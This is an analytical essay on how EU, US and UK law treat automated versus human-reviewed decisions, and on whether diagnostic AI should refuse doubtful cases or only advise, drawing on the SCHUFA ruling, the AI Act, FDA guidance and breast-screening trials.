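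The German credit agency SCHUFA relied on that reading. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

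In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision.

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly. The term can therefore include the result of calculating how likely someone is to repay a loan.
2. SCHUFA produced that result by automated processing.
3. The result affected OQ significantly. According to the Wiesbaden court, lenders draw strongly on the score, and a low one leads to a refusal in almost all cases.
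4. A narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it, because it had not calculated it.

The second step matters most for advisory systems. The Court asked whether a machine had produced the score, not whether a person at the bank had thought about the application. A clerk's signature therefore makes no difference if the score plays "a determining role" in the outcome. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), repeats this condition, but neither document gives a percentage, so national courts have to find out how much lenders actually rely on the score. A score that a lender seriously weighs against an applicant's salary and savings may still be only advice.

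A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, even if nobody complains. A national law that authorises such decisions must provide safeguards, including measures to minimise the risk of errors and a right to have a person step in. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception. The applicant also has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that she could not otherwise have got it from either company. In an Austrian case in 2025, the Court added that the explanation must show how the system used the person's data, and that a company cannot simply refuse by citing trade secrets.

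Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments, one of which would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), written after 27 July 2026, reports that Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the GDPR amendments.

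### The lesion service under Article 22

In its refusing form, the service gives an answer on 7,960 lesions a year and passes 2,040 to the dermatologist. Article 22 protects each person against a decision about that person, so the clinic can't defend the 7,960 automated answers by pointing to the 2,040 referrals. When a patient gets "harmless mole" from the program and goes home, no human has been involved. The SCHUFA judgment does not cover diagnoses, but a result that determines whether somebody gets a biopsy very probably affects them significantly. A system that refuses in doubt therefore makes automated decisions in the cases it answers, however well it selects the cases to refuse.

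The clinic also handles health data, for which the exceptions are narrower. It needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Clinics usually process health data on the ground that they need it to provide care, but that ground is not enough here. A patient can hardly give informed consent unless she knows that no doctor will look at the photograph. If she refuses, the clinic needs another way to examine her.

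A system's refusal to decide is also automated. A patient who then waits three months for a dermatologist could argue that the refusal significantly affected her, but her case is weaker because Article 22 of the GDPR aims to give people a human decision, and she is already waiting for one.

In the advisory form, the dermatologist decides all 10,000 cases, and whether Article 22 applies depends on how she decides them. In the SCHUFA case, the Court worried that neither SCHUFA nor the bank, which were separate companies, would be able or obliged to explain the score. That concern is weaker when a clinic runs the program itself, because the patient needs to ask only the clinic. But in guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities had already warned organisations against fabricating human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision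 and must consider all the relevant data, so routinely applying the machine's output does not count as human involvement.

A regulator could start by checking how often the dermatologist and the program agree. In the earlier example, where their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 81.5% of moles and melanomas. If her final diagnoses match the program's in 99% of cases, she may be copying it. But the same lesions may be easy for both, which would also raise the agreement.

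A record of the diagnosis she makes before seeing the advice would be better evidence. Suppose she first disagrees with the program on 1,850 lesions and then switches to its answer on 1,800 of them. The advice has then changed her diagnosis in nearly every case where it could, and a patient could plausibly argue that it played a determining role. If she switches on 900, after examining each of those lesions again, the argument is much weaker.

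### The AI Act's exemption for minor roles

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes judging whether people are creditworthy.

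According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it meets at least one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | It sorts incoming documents into payslips and tax returns |
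| It improves the result of a completed human activity | It polishes the wording of a letter that a loan officer has written |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | It reports that one officer has become much stricter than before |
| It does preparatory work for an assessment | It translates an applicant's foreign documents |

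Under recital 53 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance of the decision. This is a much stricter test than the one in the SCHUFA judgment. Suppose a loan officer gives a score about as much weight as the applicant's salary. The score may not play a determining role, so Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. But it clearly affects the substance of her decision, so the AI Act's exemption does not apply. Article 6(3) also makes a listed system high-risk whenever it profiles people, which leaves little room for credit scoring to be exempt.

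A developer that claims the exemption assesses its own system. It has to document the assessment before the system reaches the market and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a developer who misclassified it to avoid the rules. Most of the conditions refer to what the system "is intended" to do, so a careful description of its purpose helps the developer, but an authority may find that customers use the system differently.

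The lesion service can't use the exemption, because Article 6(3) applies only to the uses in Annex III. Medical devices instead become high-risk when they need an outside assessment, which current EU device law generally requires for software that supplies information for a diagnosis. The service is therefore high-risk whether it refuses in doubt or only advises.

### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

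Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, including interpreting the output correctly, disregarding or reversing it, and stopping the system. They must also understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (quoted by Mishcon de Reya). For the lesion service, this is a good reason to tell the dermatologist that the program can recognise only moles and melanomas.

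Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to check each answer. The Act requires this only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The refusing service could therefore satisfy Article 14 with staff who monitor its performance and can switch it off, even though nobody checks each of the 7,960 answers. Complying with the AI Act would not solve the clinic's problem with Article 22 of the GDPR.

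Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and requires the developer to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly with systems that give recommendations. The legislators evidently knew that an overseer may simply approve what the system recommends. But awareness offers limited protection, since flawed advice misled even the physicians with AI training in Qazi's trial.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act puts too much of it on developers, so it doesn't adequately cover design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, the clinic, not the developer, sets the time per patient.

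Article 26 sets out some of the clinic's duties. *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises it as requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements match several of the five conditions for holding an expert responsible. The summary does not mention time, but a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of "necessary support". The same guide considers it a failure of oversight if an override has to go through a superior, and recommends that users be able to override the system directly and that the system record each override.

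### When the AI Act's duties begin

These oversight duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Start of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

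The AI Omnibus left the wording of Articles 6(3), 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This could give a developer a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed. If the lesion service went on sale in 2027 and the developer rebuilt it in 2029 to recognise the rare tumour, the change might bring it under the Act, which otherwise would not apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a public hospital could not rely on the exemption for long.

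Medical devices may get separate treatment. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit overlapping duties. It can limit the developer's duties under Article 14 but not the deployer's under Article 26. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would go further by moving these devices to a part of the AI Act's product list to which few of the Act's provisions apply directly. If it became law, human oversight of the lesion service would depend mainly on the rules for medical devices.

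### Advice that US law does not regulate

The United States makes the sharpest distinction between advice and other medical software. A law of December 2016 removed some programs that support clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, so a developer can sell them without FDA review. Such a program has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
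2. It displays or analyses medical information, for example a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

The lesion service fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs to make a diagnosis, so it is a device whether it refuses in doubt or only advises. When it sends an answer straight to the patient, it also fails the third criterion. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's policies still cover device software meant for patients or caregivers.

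A different program could qualify. Suppose the dermatologist enters the patient's age and the lesion's width, colour and rate of growth, and the program returns "harmless mole" or "melanoma". It uses no image, and a professional reads the answer. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance it would still have failed the third criterion, because the agency required several options instead of one. One reason was automation bias, since a doctor is more likely to accept a single answer than to choose blindly from a list.

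The FDA relaxed this position on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will now exercise "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review adds that the agency dropped its view that support for time-critical decisions fails the third criterion. Only a year earlier, the agency had defended some of the positions it has now loosened when it rejected a petition against them.

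Lawyers describe the change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that software that gives a single recommendation can now fall outside the definition of a device. Covington and the National Law Review say that the software would still fail the criterion, but that the FDA does not intend to act against it. Their reading gives developers less security, because the agency could change its mind without a new law.

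The condition that only one option is "clinically appropriate" is also vague. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define it. The condition makes sense if a guideline prescribes one drug for a clearly established disease. It is harder to apply to a diagnosis, because the doctor consults the program when she doesn't know which answer is appropriate. For a rare tumour, neither of the program's two answers is appropriate.

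Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented them as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

The fourth criterion still applies, and it should be the hardest for a neural network to meet. A doctor can check a program that applies a published guideline by reading the guideline, but a neural network has no comparable text for her to read. A list of the features behind its answer would not show her which diseases the developer left out.

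The criterion concerns what the developer intends, not what doctors do. A developer can supply a full explanation and sincerely intend doctors to read it, but a clinic can then allow them only two minutes per patient. In Europe, a court that followed the SCHUFA judgment would ask how strongly the doctor relied on the output. Under the US exemption, a doctor's complete reliance on the output does not by itself make the program a device. If the program qualifies for the exemption, the FDA has not reviewed it, and the doctor may be the only person who can catch its errors.

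### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

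For most data, the Act reverses the old rule. A British bank may refuse a loan automatically without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell the applicant about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asks. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them because the Court gave it after the UK had left the EU.

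Health data remain under stricter rules. The version of the lesion service that refuses when in doubt would still need the patient's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract or legal authority. The result for the 7,960 answered cases is therefore much the same as in the EU.

When a system only advises, the law's treatment of it depends on whether human involvement is "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already interpreted that word in its guidance on AI under the old law. Under that guidance, reviewers have to check a recommendation actively instead of applying it routinely, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. They should consider all the input data and other relevant factors. A decision that involves a person may still be solely automated because of automation bias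 or a lack of interpretability.

By this standard, a dermatologist who examines the patient and sometimes overrules the program is meaningfully involved, but one who confirms 30 photographs an hour probably is not, even if her name is on every letter. Cases in between will be hard to judge, and the Act lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

### Does any law require a system to refuse?

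None of these laws requires a classifier to be able to answer "I don't know". The GDPR's right to human intervention comes close, but the patient has to request it after the program has answered. She will do so only if she doubts the answer, and a patient who has just read that her mole is harmless has little reason to doubt it. A refusal rule would send her case to a person whenever the program's confidence was low, without any request from her. The duty to minimise errors might support a demand for such a rule, but a clinic could also try to meet that duty with better training data.

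The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Its recital 75 suggests a mechanism that resembles refusal, in which a system safely interrupts its operation when it detects anomalies or operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". The recital offers this only as an example, and recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own. A developer would also have to set the boundaries, which is difficult for diseases it has no images of.

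In the United States, the criteria for exempt software do not mention refusal. When a program counts as a device, the FDA can ask during review how the developer handles patients unlike those in the training data, and can restrict the program's use.

Of the laws discussed so far, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to requiring a handover, because it provides for vehicles that alert a person to take control. This is possible partly because someone is already in the driving seat, whereas a clinic that had to refuse doubtful cases would first need a dermatologist to take them. Even without such a duty, a developer takes a risk by building a program that cannot decline to answer, because a court applying the EU's Product Liability Directive could treat it as defective.

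## Which design leaves fewer errors, and who answers for them?

The law mostly leaves developers and clinics free to choose between a system that refuses and one that only advises, so it matters which harms fewer patients. The invented lesion service allows a rough comparison. Its rates are also invented, and they differ from those in the earlier examples because the three designs have to be compared using the same rates.

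### Three totals for the same 10,000 lesions

As before, 9,800 of the lesions are moles or melanomas and 200 are rare tumours. The program misclassifies 5% of the familiar lesions (490) and all 200 rare tumours. If it runs alone, patients get 690 wrong diagnoses.

The refusing version passes 980 familiar lesions to the dermatologist, including 294 of the 490 it would have misdiagnosed, since the program tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It also passes her 100 rare tumours, half of the total. The program still makes 296 errors, 196 on familiar lesions and 100 on tumours. The dermatologist misdiagnoses 10% of the 1,080 cases she receives, which adds 108 errors and brings the total to 404.

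In the advisory version, she sees all 10,000 lesions along with the program's answers. She corrects half of the 690 wrong answers and accepts the other 345. She also wrongly rejects 1% of the 9,310 right answers, which adds 93 errors, for a total of 438.

The table shows who should answer first for each group of errors. It assumes she corrects half of the wrong answers on familiar lesions and half of those on tumours.

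| Design | Errors | Number | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Familiar lesions | 490 | The clinic, which accepted a known error rate and had nobody check |
| | Rare tumours | 200 | The developer, whose program could neither name nor refuse them |
| Refusing | Familiar lesions that the program answers | 196 | Whoever set the threshold |
| | Rare tumours that the program answers | 100 | The developer |
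| | Refused cases | 108 | The dermatologist if she was careless, the clinic if it gave her too little time |
| Advisory | Wrong advice on familiar lesions, accepted | 245 | The dermatologist, if she had the time and evidence to check it |
| | Wrong advice on rare tumours, accepted | 100 | The developer, unless it had clearly told her what the program could not recognise |
| | Right advice, rejected | 93 | The dermatologist, unless she had a good reason |

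The refusing design leaves only 34 fewer errors than the advisory one, but at ten minutes a case it takes 180 hours of the dermatologist's time a year instead of 1,667. Compared with the program alone, the refusing design prevents about 1.6 errors per hour of her work, and the advisory design prevents about 0.15.

The designs also divide the blame differently. The dermatologist is the first person to ask about 108 of the 404 errors in the refusing design and 338 of the 438 in the advisory design. A developer who worries about lawsuits may therefore prefer to sell an advisory system even where a refusing one would leave fewer errors.

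### When the order reverses

Two of the invented rates matter most: the share of rare tumours that the program refuses, *r*, and the share of wrong answers that the dermatologist corrects, *c*. With the other rates unchanged, the totals are

refusing: 494 − 180r

advisory: 783 − 690c.

A system that can refuse leaves 494 errors if it refuses no tumours. Each refusal replaces a certain error with a 10% chance that the dermatologist gets the tumour wrong, so refusing all 200 would remove 180 errors. An advisory system leaves 783 errors if the dermatologist corrects none of its errors, because she still rejects some of its right answers.

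If the program refuses only 20% of the tumours, the refusing design leaves 458 errors and the advisory design leaves 438. If the program refuses half of them but the dermatologist corrects 60% of wrong answers instead of 50%, the refusing design leaves 404 errors and the advisory design leaves 369. The two designs leave the same number of errors if the dermatologist corrects 55% of wrong answers when the program refuses half of the tumours, or 47% when it refuses 20%.

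With figures from real experiments, the two designs leave almost the same number of errors. When the best algorithms in the 2019 skin-lesion contest were shown a disease they had not been trained on, they recognised it as unfamiliar 11% of the time, and r = 0.11 gives 474 errors. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment were right on 45.5% of the images with a wrong suggestion, and c = 0.455 gives 469. The least experienced were right on 19.8%, which would leave 646 errors, not many fewer than the program alone. Because these figures come from different tasks, they don't show which design would work better in a real clinic. They do suggest that a clinic should measure both rates before buying either system.

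The totals also count a needless biopsy the same as a missed tumour. On rare tumours alone, the program makes 200 errors, the refusing design 110 and the advisory design 100. A clinic that cares mostly about patients with rare tumours might choose the advisory design despite its higher total.

### Refusing some cases and advising on the rest

A clinic could also combine the designs. The program would give no advice on the 1,080 cases it refuses and would advise on the other 8,920, and the dermatologist would decide all 10,000. She would again make 108 errors on the refused cases. If she corrected half of the program's 296 wrong answers on the rest, 148 errors would remain, and if she rejected 1% of its 8,624 right answers, she would add 86 more. The total would be 342 errors, fewer than with either design alone.

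This is probably too optimistic, because the 296 remaining errors are the ones the program was confident about, and people tend to follow confident advice. The combination beats plain refusal only if she corrects more than 29% of those errors, and it requires her to look at every lesion again.

Breast screening provides the best field evidence on such combinations. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In Germany, a consensus conference discusses the case if either radiologist finds it suspicious, and the woman comes back for further tests if the suspicion remains. Most women screened are healthy, so the radiologists spend much of their time looking at normal images.

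### A simulation of refusal

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a screening system that refuses when in doubt. Their program gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. It classifies examinations that score below a lower limit as normal and those above an upper limit as suspicious. It refers the rest to a radiologist without suggesting a classification.

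The test used stored mammograms from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Who reads | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of examinations the program correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Program alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
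| Program and radiologist, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Program and radiologist, more cleared and fewer alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Program and radiologist, fewer cleared and more alarms | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The program did worse than a radiologist when it had to answer every case, but it improved the result when it answered only the cases it was confident about. The lower rows show how the result depends on the chosen limits. A screening programme that sets them to save the most work finds slightly fewer cancers than a single radiologist would.

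The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the simulation could not count cancers that both radiologists had missed. It also left out images from less common makes of equipment, which are a likely source of unfamiliar cases. Vara, the company that develops the program, funded the study.

### Advice and silence in German screening

A commercial version of Vara's program then went into use at 12 German sites, but in an advisory role. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, the study of its use there, for 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023.

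The program tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal before a radiologist read them. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The program provided no assessment of the remaining 42% or so. It therefore advised on some examinations and refused on others, while radiologists decided every case.

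Radiologists could use the program or their usual software for each examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the program. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate, the share of women called back for tests, was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI-supported group and 38.3 in the other.

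More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Some women with an extra diagnosis may therefore have had unnecessary treatment. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to find out how many.

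Some radiologists used the program to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the difficult ones, partly because the program lacked a zoom function they liked. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher in the AI-supported group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model, although it held up in several checks.

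The alerts are an example of advice working as intended. In the AI-supported group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after judging the examination unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer, about one in eight of all the cancers found in the group. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women with cancer. If one of those women later falls ill, there will be a record that a radiologist dismissed a correct warning, and mock jurors judged such dismissals harshly.

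The "normal" tags carry the opposite risk, because the radiologist sees them first. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with this tag and 30 seconds for those without an opinion. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000) in the AI-supported group and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) in the other group. The numbers are small and unadjusted, so chance or the radiologists' choice of software could explain the gap, but it would also be expected if the tag made radiologists less careful.

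The researchers also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal, which would have made the program fully automatic for more than half of the women. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The 20 women whose cancers radiologists found despite the tag would have gone undiagnosed at that screening. But radiologists also recalled 1,885 women with this tag who did not have cancer, about 94 for each cancer they found.

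A screening programme could reasonably accept that exchange. It and the developer would then have to answer for the 20 missed cancers, since no radiologist would have seen the images. In the advisory version, a radiologist who spent 16 seconds on an image and missed the cancer would have to answer for the error, because they signed the report.

### The final results from Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's self-selection problem by assigning women to the two groups at random. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious regions if the score was 8 or more. It was an advisory system because it never refused and never cleared a woman on its own, but its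 score also determined whether a second radiologist would look. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, and its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, while others grew afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

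| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% more as "not worse", so the trial narrowly met that standard. The higher sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

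The trial is good evidence that a program can take over part of the second radiologist's role without more cancers being missed. It also changes who answers for a missed cancer. Two radiologists used to share that responsibility, and now one often has it alone because a program scored the image as low-risk. That radiologist still has to read the image carefully, but the screening programme that removed the second radiologist should answer for the cancers a second radiologist would have caught.

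The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, known as GEMINI, tested a different arrangement. Two radiologists or other trained readers judged each mammogram without seeing the program's result, and a third settled any disagreement. Two or three senior readers looked again only if the initial decision was against a recall and the program recommended one. This is the most cautious form of advice, and it resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, except that it applies only when the program recommends a recall and the readers do not. It protects the readers' independence but adds work.

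Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. Designs in which the program sorted cases by risk found as many cancers as standard reading, with 11% fewer recalls and 44 to 70% fewer initial readings. Designs in which the program replaced one of the two readers also found about as many cancers, but their effect on recalls varied widely. Most of the studies were simulations with old images, so they could not measure how radiologists behave when they see the program's output.

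### Learning when to hand over

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) proposed with Google Research, is a pure refusing system that works alongside an existing diagnostic program. For each past case, it needs the program's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it learns at which scores the program is more reliable than the clinicians. In a new case, it either accepts the program's answer or passes the case to the clinicians, so it is a form of learning to defer.

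On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15%, but only with three of the five diagnostic programs tested. Google DeepMind called the setting "hypothetical", since no patient's care depended on the result.

CoDoC relies on the confidence score, so like Chow's rule it would accept a confident wrong answer about a rare tumour.

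*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested several arrangements, including the reverse one, in which the program makes the final decision when the radiologist is uncertain. In this retrospective study, all the arrangements with AI improved on unaided reading. But the reverse arrangement seems risky for unfamiliar cases. A radiologist may be uncertain because she has noticed something strange, and the decision would then go to a program that cannot detect it.

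### How to choose

A clinic is usually limited first by its number of cases and its experts' hours. If the lesion clinic has only 200 hours of a dermatologist's time, she has 72 seconds per lesion with an advisory system. Advice would then be the better choice only if she could correct 55% of wrong answers at that speed, which is hard to believe. With the refusing system, she could give each refused case the full ten minutes in 180 hours. A practice with 600 lesions a year needs only 100 hours to review them all, so it has much less reason to let a program decide alone.

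When experts are scarce, the harm from delay can outweigh the benefit of fewer errors. Refusing in doubt prevents 286 errors compared with the program alone, but 1,080 patients may have to wait. If waiting did each of them more than about a quarter of the harm of a wrong diagnosis, it would be better to let the program answer. If all 10,000 patients have to wait for the dermatologist under an advisory system, the program alone is better once a wait does more than a fortieth of the harm of a wrong diagnosis. For urgent conditions, it may be better to have the program set the order of the queue. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes using Mirai, a free risk model, in this way to get women at high risk of cancer examined sooner.

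The share of unfamiliar cases can outweigh the savings in time. With the original rates, refusing leaves fewer errors as long as rare tumours make up less than about 8% of the lesions. If the program refuses only a fifth of the rare tumours, that limit falls to 1.4%, which is below this clinic's 2% share of rare tumours. Above the limit, advice leaves fewer errors because the dermatologist at least sees every patient.

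A clinic rarely knows this share in advance, and a developer's tests may not reveal it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography program at 12 British sites, without letting it affect any woman's care, the images differed enough from the earlier test data that the developers had to reset the program's threshold. This is a good reason to begin with advice and automate later, as Leibig and colleagues suggest screening programmes could do step by step. While experts still see every case, the clinic can count the errors that a refusing system would have let through. The experts should read some cases without the program's answer, or automation bias will hide some of the errors.

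All of this assumes the user is an expert. Suppose a nurse with no training in dermatology reviews the program's answers, corrects 10% of the wrong ones and rejects 1% of the right ones. The clinic ends up with 714 errors, 24 more than if nobody had reviewed them. At this program's error rate, a reviewer who rejects 1% of the right answers must correct at least 13.5% of the wrong ones to avoid adding errors.

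For users like her, a refusing system makes more sense, as long as it sends the doubtful cases to an expert elsewhere. The retinal screening program IDx-DR comes close to this, since it refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist. If no expert is available, as with many phone apps, the choice is between no system and a fully automatic one, whose developer is primarily responsible for its errors on unfamiliar cases.
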